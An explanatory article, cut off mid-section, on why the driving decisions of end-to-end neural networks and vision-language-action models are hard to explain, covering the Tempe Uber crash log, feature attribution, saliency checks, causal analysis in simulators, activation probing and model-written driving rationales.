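# Explaining a neural network's driving decisions in words: why it is hard and what the explanations guarantee

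## What a driving network does and what counts as explaining it

The software of a self-driving car turns data from cameras and other sensors into a trajectory, a list of positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds. A controller then works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory. In many current cars, a neural network does most of the processing that produces the trajectory. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the network's output is close to the desired output. No engineer writes down the steps from input to output. A driving network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory.

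When a car driven by a neural network does something unexpected, passengers, engineers and courts ask why, and developers have begun to build networks that write an answer in ordinary language. How well that answer explains the car's behavior depends on how the network produced the trajectory and on what the person asking wanted to know.

### From camera frames to a trajectory

Suppose a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. In a modular system, the older design, separately built programs handle the scene in turn. Perception finds the objects in the sensor data and gives each a class, a position and a speed. Prediction assigns each object a likely path. Planning picks a trajectory that keeps to the route and stays clear of those paths. Each stage passes the next a result that a person can read, so the log might read "object 14, pedestrian, 22 metres ahead; path enters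 our lane in two seconds; slow down". If the car failed to slow down, an engineer could look for the first wrong line. The survey *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists among the design's advantages that clear intermediate results help engineers find the root cause of an error.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how much investigators can establish from such a log. A test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that examines serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The software discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it never identified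 that she was crossing. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed.

The same log records the car slowing from 44.6 to 43.2 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The software was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, though a bystander could easily have thought it was responding to the woman. The readable stages did nothing to protect her, but they let the investigators identify which steps failed and rule out the explanation that the car slowed because of her.

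An end-to-end system replaces this chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to planned path, without separately built stages that exchange readable results. An early and small example makes the mechanics easy to follow. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built a controller that takes the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, each shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels in three colours, which makes 172,800 numbers. Five layers of learned filters turn these into a grid of feature vectors, one list of numbers for each region of the image. The network gives each region a weight, adds up the weighted vectors, and computes from the sum two numbers: an acceleration and a change of course. (Most current networks put out a trajectory instead.)

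Training compares those two numbers with what a human driver did in the same footage and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. No term in that calculation refers to pedestrians. If the network learns to brake at crossings, this is because braking there brought its numbers closer to the drivers' numbers. Its cue for braking could be the person, the striped paint or the brake lights of the car ahead, and the intermediate values that carry the cue have no labels.

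Developers accept this loss because a network trained as a whole can, in principle, keep whatever information helps the driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that in a modular system, engineers may tune the perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, while the planner works from a summary that has already lost information. For example, "Pedestrian, 22 metres" leaves out that the pedestrian has just looked up and seen the car.

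Many systems mix the two designs. Guan and colleagues use "end-to-end" more broadly than the definition above, for any system whose parts are trained towards the final driving output, and they note that many influential ones keep structured intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network of this kind. Its components pass each other embeddings, lists of numbers without fixed meanings, and training runs through the whole network. The network also outputs objects and road elements that a person can read, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates,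 but Waymo competes with these companies and has spent more than fifteen years developing its own approach.

The mixed design makes the network's decisions only partly explainable. A readable object list shows that the network detected the pedestrian, but not that the detection affected the trajectory, because the embeddings carry other information that bypasses the list.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds language to all this. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

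a = H(F(x)).

Here x stands for the inputs, which are camera images, the car's own speed, and perhaps an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is the backbone, a large model that handles both images and text. H is the action head, which turns the backbone's internal state into a driving output a. This output is commonly a list of waypoints (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, each a point on the ground that the car should reach at a set time. Some heads compute the waypoints directly, some choose among candidate paths, and some refine random noise into a path.

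Because the backbone can produce text, a VLA can also describe the scene and its intended manoeuvre before or while it produces the trajectory. Papers call this text chain of thought; "written reasoning" is a plainer name. The formula does not specify whether the text helps produce the waypoints. In some VLAs, the head uses both the text and the images. In others, the backbone passes guidance to a separate planner, or produces the text and the trajectory as separate outputs. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that text with no influence on the planner may still be perfectly readable.

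Suppose the car at the crossing is driven by a VLA, which slows the car and reports "slowing for the pedestrian". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sentence a "double promise". It implies that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a relevant cause of the slowing. Neither claim follows from the fact that the car slowed or that a pedestrian was there.

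### Four questions inside "why did it do that?"

People who ask why the car slowed may want to know any of the following:

- What in the scene produced the action?
- What would have changed it?
- What will the car do next time?
- Was the action permitted?

Part of this list is standard. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) adopts Doshi-Velez and Kortz's requirement that an explanation answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The third question bears on what the car will do next time. The three do not include whether the action was permitted. That is a different kind of question, because answering it means comparing the action with a rule and does not require looking inside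 the network.

An explanation can answer one question well and the others badly. Suppose the car had two cues, the pedestrian and the brake lights of a car ahead, and either alone would have been enough to slow it. "Slowing for the pedestrian" then names a real cause, but a passenger would be wrong to conclude that the car would have kept its speed if the crossing had been empty. An engineer can check this with an intervention, a test that changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and observes the output. If the engineer erases the pedestrian from the frames and runs the network again, the network still outputs a trajectory that slows the car, because of the brake lights ahead.

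The sentence is also little help in predicting what the network will do at the next crossing, such as whether it would respond the same way to a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. The Tempe software had a class for pedestrians but never applied it to the woman in the road.

A true report of why a car acted does not show that the action was legal. Suppose the law requires a full stop for anyone on the crossing, and the car slows to walking pace and rolls past a pedestrian. The report of why it slowed is true, but the car has still broken the law. Conversely, a full stop at the line is lawful even if a shadow on the asphalt triggered it.

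Zablocki and colleagues distinguish between passengers, who need grounds for trust, engineers, who look for failure modes, and courts and insurers, who settle liability. User studies that they review suggest that short explanations work best for passengers and build more trust when given before the car acts than after. A court wants an exhaustive account afterwards, so "Slowing for the pedestrian" suits a passenger but would give a court too little detail.

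### Plausible, faithful, guaranteed

The most useful distinction in this field comes from research on language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A complete printout of the network's weights and intermediate values would be faithful, but nobody could make sense of it. Their example of the opposite case is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is then attached to a model. Its sentences will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case when the stakes are high, such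 as when a judge mistakes a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the real one.

This failure is easy to make with driving data. To teach a model to explain driving, Kim and colleagues collected descriptions and reasons for some 26,000 actions in dashcam footage, such as "the car slows down" with "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The annotators watched videos of human-driven cars and wrote from the point of view of a driving instructor, without access to the driver's thoughts. A model that matches their sentences perfectly has therefore learned what an instructor would write. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations treated as true are often an observer's rationalizations, and that nobody can obtain a human record of what went on inside a network.

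People also prefer explanations that give a purpose. In the experiment behind *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants explained what vehicles in short clips were doing. Explanations written to a prompt about purposes were more satisfying than those written to a prompt about what would have changed the behaviour, whether the driver was a human or a machine. "Slowing for the pedestrian" gives a purpose, so people will tend to like it even if it is false. Explanations of what would have changed the behaviour are less satisfying, but an intervention can test them directly.

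For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it matches the model's workings, and if they knew the workings, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights sensible words whenever the model is right and punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

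Where an explanation comes from also matters. Kim and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it draws on the network's internal state, and a rationalization if it justifies the behaviour after the fact. In the introspective versions they built, the part that writes the sentence either reuses the image regions that the controller weighted most heavily or is penalized in training for looking elsewhere. Their rationalizing version has no such tie to the controller. Even an introspective explanation can be wrong, because a heavily weighted region at the crossing may contain both the pedestrian and the painted stripes, and the sentence can name the wrong one. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other. They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information.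 They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that must hold whenever its listed assumptions hold, whereas a measurement shows only what happened in the cases tried. OmniDrive, one of the VLAs that Manalu and colleagues considered for their tests, provides an example. Its planning head does not take the written reasoning as input, so rewriting the text cannot change the trajectory if the sensor data, the weights and any random draws stay the same. This follows from how the network is connected, so no driving test is needed to confirm it. The guarantee is discouraging, though, because it means the text plays no part in steering the car.

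Suppose a car has slowed at ten thousand crossings when it wrote "slowing for the pedestrian". This is good evidence about similar crossings, but it does not guarantee that the car will always slow, because nothing in the network rules out an exception. Engineers could make the claim hold by adding a check that rejects any trajectory that fails to slow after that sentence. The guarantee would then depend on the check working, and it would still not cover whether there was a pedestrian. Guarantees about road rules also depend on assumptions. A rule to yield to every object classed as a pedestrian could have held without exception in Tempe and still not protected the woman, because it assumes that the system classes pedestrians correctly.

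Zablocki and colleagues argue that explanations are in demand partly as a fallback, because society would like performance guarantees for something as dangerous as driving, but nobody can list and test every situation. There are four main views on how to deal with this difficulty. One is that the model should write its reasons, so that people can read them and developers can train on them. Another is that the decision should pass through named concepts, such as "pedestrian on the crossing", so that people read the same quantities the planner uses. A third is that written rules should constrain the trajectory, whatever the network's reasons were. The last is that the car should be judged by its driving record, with reasons optional.

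## Why a crash is hard to trace back through the network

Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end network brakes hard on an open road and the car behind hits it. The developer has kept every camera frame, weight and intermediate value. Engineers can run the frames through the network again and get the same trajectory, as long as they also fix any random draws. They can follow the arithmetic from any pixel to any waypoint.

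Engineers still can't single out a cause, because almost every number in the network contributed to the decision. Even in the small controller that Kim and colleagues built, a change to nearly any pixel could shift the acceleration slightly. Someone who asks why the car braked wants a short list of things in the scene that made the difference. To draw up that list, an engineer has to make choices that the network's weights don't determine: what counts as a thing, what would have been there in its place, and how to divide the credit when several things acted together.

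### Two inputs, three ways to divide the credit

The difficulty already arises with two inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and let x₂ be 1 if the car ahead has its brake lights on, with 0 meaning absent. Here are two networks small enough to write in one line each:

brake = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

brake = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both inputs equal 1, both networks output 1, which means full braking. The max network brakes only when it gets both cues, while the min network brakes when it gets either.

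The simplest way to assign credit is to set one input to 0 and record how far the output falls. In the min network, removing either input cancels the braking, so each seems wholly responsible. In the max network, removing either input alone changes nothing, so neither seems responsible, even though the inputs caused the car to brake.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input moves slightly from its current value. The max network's output rises or falls by the same amount as either input, so both gradients are 1. In the min network, the inputs add up to 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change to either has no effect and both gradients are 0.

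The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here, both inputs start at 0 and are switched on one at a time, in every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output when it is switched on. In the max network, the first input switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In the min network, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input therefore averages ½ in both networks.

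| Method | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in the max network | Credit to x₁ and x₂ in the min network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Removal assigns two units of credit for one unit of braking in the max network, and none in the min network. Shapley values add up to the right total, but they are identical for both networks, even though the min network will brake and the max network will drive on if there is a pedestrian at the next crossing and no car ahead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently rich classes of models, a family of methods that includes Shapley values can predict how the output would respond to a changed input no better than random guessing.

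The min network behaves like the car at the crossing, which would have slowed for either the pedestrian or the brake lights. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions for VLAs, includes a similar case, in which a slow car ahead keeps the VLA's car slow even if the light turns green.

Philosophers have long known of events with more than one sufficient cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) retells an example in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would have been enough to start the fire. Under the "but-for" test, A is a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A, so neither arsonist caused the fire. Both are causes under actual causality, a theory that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to explain particular past events. The theory also covers cases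 where one cause takes effect before another can. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives, only Suzy's throw is a cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A saliency map extends this kind of calculation to a camera frame. Software computes a credit for each pixel, most simply the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel's brightness, and shows the most influential pixels as bright patches. Removing an input is harder here than in the toy case, because no pixel value means that nothing is there. If a black rectangle replaces the pedestrian, the network may react to the rectangle itself. Gradients avoid that problem, but in a situation like the min network's, the map can be dark over both the pedestrian and the brake lights.

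In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular maps barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels, where a network can only memorise individual examples. Plain gradients passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, a method known for its crisp pictures, produced almost the same map after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Viewers found them convincing because the outlines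 matched objects they could see in the image.

The randomisation test has faults too, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Uninformative, noisy maps can score well on it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong after the upper layers are randomised, so even a good map may change less than the test requires. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a map, but passing it is little evidence that the map is faithful.

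Engineers still use such maps on driving networks, but more cautiously. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPAD, which score candidate trajectories and choose the best. To make their maps, they passed the chosen trajectory's score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to each part's contribution. They list several ways the maps can mislead. A heat map is a poor way to show that the network responded to the weather or the lighting. It may also highlight everything except the relevant object. In GTRS, the layout of the image-processing layers can concentrate credit in the middle of the picture and hide the real signal.

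The clearest finding about an input was that removing iPAD's backward-facing camera did not change the internal features being tracked, and that there was no measurable gradient from the output to that camera. An engineer can conclude that the planner was not using the rear view, which would matter a great deal after a bad lane change.

### When the network has learned the wrong cue

A heat map may correctly identify the cue a network uses even when that cue is a bad one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human from video shot inside the car. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver by braking when the light is on, without detecting pedestrians, and it scores very well on recorded drives. Once the network is in control, the light comes on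 only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the light does not stop the car. A network trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it gets less information.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games and simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's inputs. They could not tell from recordings which inputs the network should use, because the good and bad cues always appeared together. To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then found which inputs to keep through trial runs or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

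Motzkus and Bernhard found something similar in GTRS. The planner has separate outputs that score each trajectory for collisions, progress, traffic-light compliance and so on. Internal features that respond to a car ahead influenced all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. A car close in front often means there is a junction, so the network had learned to use it as a cue for the light. This will usually help, but it could make the score unreliable at a red light with no car in front.

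Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes, which should make driving easier. With all the other vehicles gone, the driving policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. More training data reduced the effect. The policies had probably learned to use other cars to tell where the road goes, because the training recordings mostly show busy roads. An investigator who looked only at a crash on an empty road would have trouble discovering this, because there would be no other cars in any of the frames.

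### Errors that begin before the last second

A driving network may replan ten times a second, and each decision changes where the car is and therefore what its cameras see next. Suppose a car drifts left to avoid a puddle and two seconds later has to swerve away from an oncoming van. A heat map for the swerve will correctly mark the van, but the car only had to swerve because it had drifted left to avoid the puddle.

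In the Tempe crash, the readable log let investigators follow such an error back in time. The NTSB obtained the labels and predicted paths that Uber's modular software had assigned to the woman with the bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
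| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

After each change of label, the software had no earlier positions to use and usually treated the woman as stationary. Whenever the label held for a moment, it assumed that she was travelling along her lane like other traffic. It could predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only if it had continuously classed them as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the car to withhold braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the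 operator took over. The operator had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show. When the second was up, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software began to slow the car gradually.

The log shows an error in the rule about changed labels that began about four seconds before the system withheld braking. Someone who looked only at the last second would miss this error and blame the withheld braking. Because the error was specific, Uber could repair it, and it changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though this is Uber's own estimate. The sequence of labels in the log does not explain why the classification kept changing.

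A pure end-to-end network in the same car would have left the sensor frames, the weights and a series of trajectories, if the developer had stored them and disclosure rules gave investigators access. If it had made the same mistake, the trajectories would have run roughly straight ahead until about the last second. Investigators could not have told from the trajectories whether the network had failed to detect the woman, had detected her but predicted that she would stay in her lane, or had predicted that she would cross but planned badly. To find out, they would have had to rerun the network on altered scenes or decode its intermediate values.

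### Rerunning the crash with obstacles removed

Elimelech and colleagues altered the scene and reran the simulation, without examining the network's internals. They used LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a car has to reach the end of a winding track with round obstacles. A neural network receives an image from a simulated laser scanner and sets the car's acceleration and steering.

Each obstacle gets a switch, set to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is removed. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no longer does so if any one of them is removed. Elimelech and colleagues count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. Without this rule, if the car got past the original crash site and hit something further on, the method would treat that as the crash to be explained. They also leave out obstacles that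 the car had not yet observed when it crashed.

Trying every subset is certain to find the smallest explanation, but the number of subsets doubles with each obstacle. The faster method therefore spends some runs on ranking the obstacles first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles and rerun the simulation each time.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller one that also worked.
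3. Give each obstacle a "degree of responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to.
4. Starting from an empty track, put the obstacles back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs.
5. If a smaller explanation is wanted, try all subsets of the obstacles now on the track.

The tests covered 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. The faster method with all five steps took 399 when it used 200 runs for the ranking, and its explanations were just as small, with a median of three obstacles. Without the last step, it took 109 runs at the setting that needed the fewest, but the median explanation grew to 9.5 of the 15 obstacles. With six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed fewer runs than the faster method because it took 64, and the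 ranking alone took more than that.

The method thus reduces computation by a factor of roughly three for an explanation of the same quality and ten for a much looser one. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026) claims "orders of magnitude" less computation, which these results do not support. The press release also mentions causes that the car passed miles before a crash. An early obstacle can appear in an explanation because each test reruns the whole drive. But the method treats all obstacles as simultaneous inputs, as Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge, so the explanation does not show where on the track an obstacle affected the driving.

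A sufficient explanation also doesn't show which change would prevent a crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together does. The paper calls such a set a necessary explanation, meaning a change to the original scene that prevents the crash when no part of that change would be enough.

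These definitions distinguish the two networks in the toy case, which the Shapley value could not do. In the max network, the only sufficient explanation is both inputs together, either input alone is a necessary explanation, and each input has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the min network, either input alone is a sufficient explanation, the only necessary explanation is both inputs together, and each input has a degree of responsibility of ½.

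Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for necessary explanations in LiteRacer and in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. The ranking reduced the number of runs less in MetaDrive. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 264 runs to 60, while on a curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324. How much the ranking helps evidently depends on the scene and the driving network.

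Removal is a crude change that can leave too many possible causes. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a crash in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* where removing any one of five obstacles prevents the collision, so all five get a responsibility of 1, just like the inputs of the max network. They therefore move the obstacles instead and score each one as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change they found that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. Three of the obstacles then score higher (0.90, 0.66 and 0.55) than the other two (0.38 and 0.36).

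Those three obstacles are enough to cause the crash on an empty track. But in the full scene, removing one of the other two prevents it, so some of the remaining obstacles must then be making the car avoid the crash. Adding obstacles can therefore make a crash less likely, which never happens in the toy networks. It can also make a crash more likely, so we can't work out an object's effect without specifying what else was in the scene.

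Using these methods on a street crash would require a simulation accurate enough for the network to repeat its mistake. The simulation would have to include other road users who react to the car, whereas the obstacles in these papers stand still. Even then, the methods would only list objects, and an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know how it used them.

### Reading the activations

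Activations are the intermediate values a network computes for a given input. Reading them one by one is rarely informative. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because networks learn more features than they have units.

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations for many scenes, and train a simple classifier to predict something they can name, such as whether a vehicle is ahead, from a weighted sum of those activations. If the classifier works on new scenes, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the technique to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and notes that researchers have since used it to find the state of the board inside a network that plays Othello. A successful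 probe, like a readable object list, does not show that the information affected the trajectory.

Researchers test whether information in a network's activations affects its output by changing the activations and watching the output. By 2025, Tas and Wagner had done this in *Words in Motion* for networks that forecast how road users move. They found directions in the activations that correspond to properties such as speed, and pushing the activations along one of these directions changed the forecast accordingly.

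A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that finds features without starting from a list of names. It learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a dictionary, and researchers then look at the scenes in which each entry is most active to guess what it represents. One dictionary of 256 entries, with 64 used at a time, reproduced over 99% of the variation in GTRS's activations. Motzkus and Bernhard found entries for a car ahead that differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour, and one for yellow road markings at left turns. They do not think it feasible to give every entry a clear meaning. Some developers avoid this guesswork by building named quantities into the network from the start.

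Motzkus and Bernhard measured an entry's influence by setting it to its average value and recording how the trajectory scores changed. Like the earlier removal tests, this can miss an entry's influence. They note that several entries hold partly redundant information about the car ahead, so switching off one may show little effect because the others make up for it. However, they report that suppressing entries linked to errors improved collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance without retraining, which is better evidence of influence than a probe's accuracy.

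*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a single-camera planner. A small add-on reduced the error in choosing a trajectory by 3.44% when given the autoencoders' dictionary entries, more than it did without them. The entries evidently carry useful information, though the gain is small.

Jeon and colleagues have done the work closest to a crash investigation. They probed a policy that imitates recorded drivers, another that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, a published traffic-forecasting model. All three receive lists of vehicles and map data rather than camera images, which makes the task easier than for an end-to-end network. The probes predicted where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 64 squares. In the imitating policy, the signal for a vehicle that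 was about to collide with the car was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the collision, and became concentrated only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The policy that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so seldom that there was less evidence.

Investigators could read this kind of information directly from the Tempe log, but without such a log they would have to decode it. Jeon and colleagues then edited the activations to change the predicted position of the other vehicle, and used another probe to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the policy trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. In most of these cases, they introduced an artificial conflict to see whether the plan would avoid it. In only 34 did they test whether correcting a wrong prediction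 repaired the plan. The plan did not change in more than a third of all cases, so a wrong prediction found inside a network did not necessarily cause the crash.

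## The case for having the model write its reasons

An engineer who decodes a driving network's activations has to guess which quantities to look for, and a quantity that turns up may have had no effect on how the car drove. Many developers have instead built models that write reasons for their decisions as they drive. People already ask and answer "why" in words, so they wouldn't need special tools to question such a model.

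Kim and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2018. Their controller already produced an attention map, which shows how heavily the controller weighted each region of the image. The map narrows down the possible causes, because a region with no weight cannot affect the output. But it does not connect a particular action to a particular thing, as "slowing down because the light is red" does. A passenger would also find it easier to hear a sentence than to replay a map, and could understand the sentence without knowing how the system works.

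### Learning to explain from recorded drives

Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, or BDD-X, to train a network to write such sentences. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, or some 77 hours of driving. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to hire people who knew US driving rules. For each action, an annotator wrote what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). Annotators could pause the video and move back and forth through it, so they could see how a scene ended before explaining what the driver did at the start.

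A network that trains on these sentences learns how people justify driving, so its reasons need not match what the controller responded to. Kim and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by tying the text generator to the controller's attention. One version of the generator reuses the controller's weights. The other computes its own, and training adds a penalty for each frame in proportion to

Σ cᵢ · ln(cᵢ / gᵢ),

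where cᵢ is the controller's weight on region i and gᵢ is the generator's. Suppose the image has three regions, showing a pedestrian, the crossing's stripes and a parked van. If the controller weights them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the generator weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum is 0.6 × ln 7, or about 1.17. It falls to zero when the two sets of weights are equal, so training pushes the generator to look where the controller looks.

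In both versions, the generator also receives the acceleration and change of course that the controller has just computed. The generated sentence does not feed back into the controller, so editing it would not change the car's motion. Kim and colleagues report that aligning the attention generally brought the generated explanations closer to the human ones, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

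### From commentary to driving

LINGO-1, which the British company Wayve presented in September 2023, commented on drives and answered questions about them. Davies (2023), in *UK AI company launches self-drive tech that explains actions*, reports an example that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, gave at a festival. When asked about hazards on a street in north London, LINGO-1 named a row of parked cars, and when asked why, it answered that a pedestrian might step out from between them. A heat map could have marked the parked cars, but it could not have shown that the hazard was a possible pedestrian who was not in the picture.

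Wayve also argued that language would help a model learn to drive. According to The Decoder's summary, developers could replace thousands of clips of cars braking for pedestrians with a few clips and short texts on how the car should behave and what it should consider. Language models have also learned general knowledge from the internet, such as what it means when a bus has stopped in front of a school. A driving model built on one could use that knowledge in situations too rare to appear often in driving data. Wayve predicted that explanations in natural language would "transform the learning and explainability of self-driving technology". Kendall was more modest in Fortune (2023), where he called LINGO "not perfect" and compared it to a beachhead for further research.

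A system can describe the street correctly and still misdescribe what the car is doing. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a driving model with co-authors at Wayve, notes that when systems learn language by answering questions about images, their answers can be inconsistent with their behaviour unless the answers are tied to their actions. Later designs therefore produce the text and the trajectory in the same model, but differ in how the text can influence the trajectory.

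LINGO-2, Wayve's successor to LINGO-1, drives the car as well as commenting. According to Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, which carries the company's announcement, it was the first VLA tested on public roads. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* reports that a vision model turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model uses these, along with the car's speed and route, to produce both a trajectory and commentary. Unlike the outputs of Kim and colleagues' generator and controller, these two have a common source, but that does not ensure that the commentary helps to determine the trajectory.

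Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, outputs a trajectory as text, with the waypoint coordinates written as ordinary numerals, and it can write a rationale before them. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the rationale can affect the coordinates that follow.

AutoVLA also keeps everything in one sequence, but it represents motion with special action tokens that follow the text. It can choose whether to reason first or output the action directly. When it skips the reasoning, there is no written reason to inspect.

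ORION separates the language model from the part that generates the path. It condenses what the language model has worked out into a single planning token, a list of numbers that the path generator reads. The sentences the language model writes can affect the path only through this token, and a person cannot tell from the token how much of the text it contains.

### How Alpamayo's text reaches the path

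NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has published the fullest account of a driving model that writes reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that written reasoning should help the system drive as well as make it easier to interpret. The model writes what NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", a sentence or two linking a driving decision to its causes. NVIDIA's example for its later Alpamayo 1.5 is an instruction to nudge left for more clearance from construction cones.

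The model has two main parts. The backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and then writes the reason. The action expert, a smaller network, produces the path. For each token the backbone processes, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. When the backbone writes its next token, it uses the keys to calculate how much to draw from each value.

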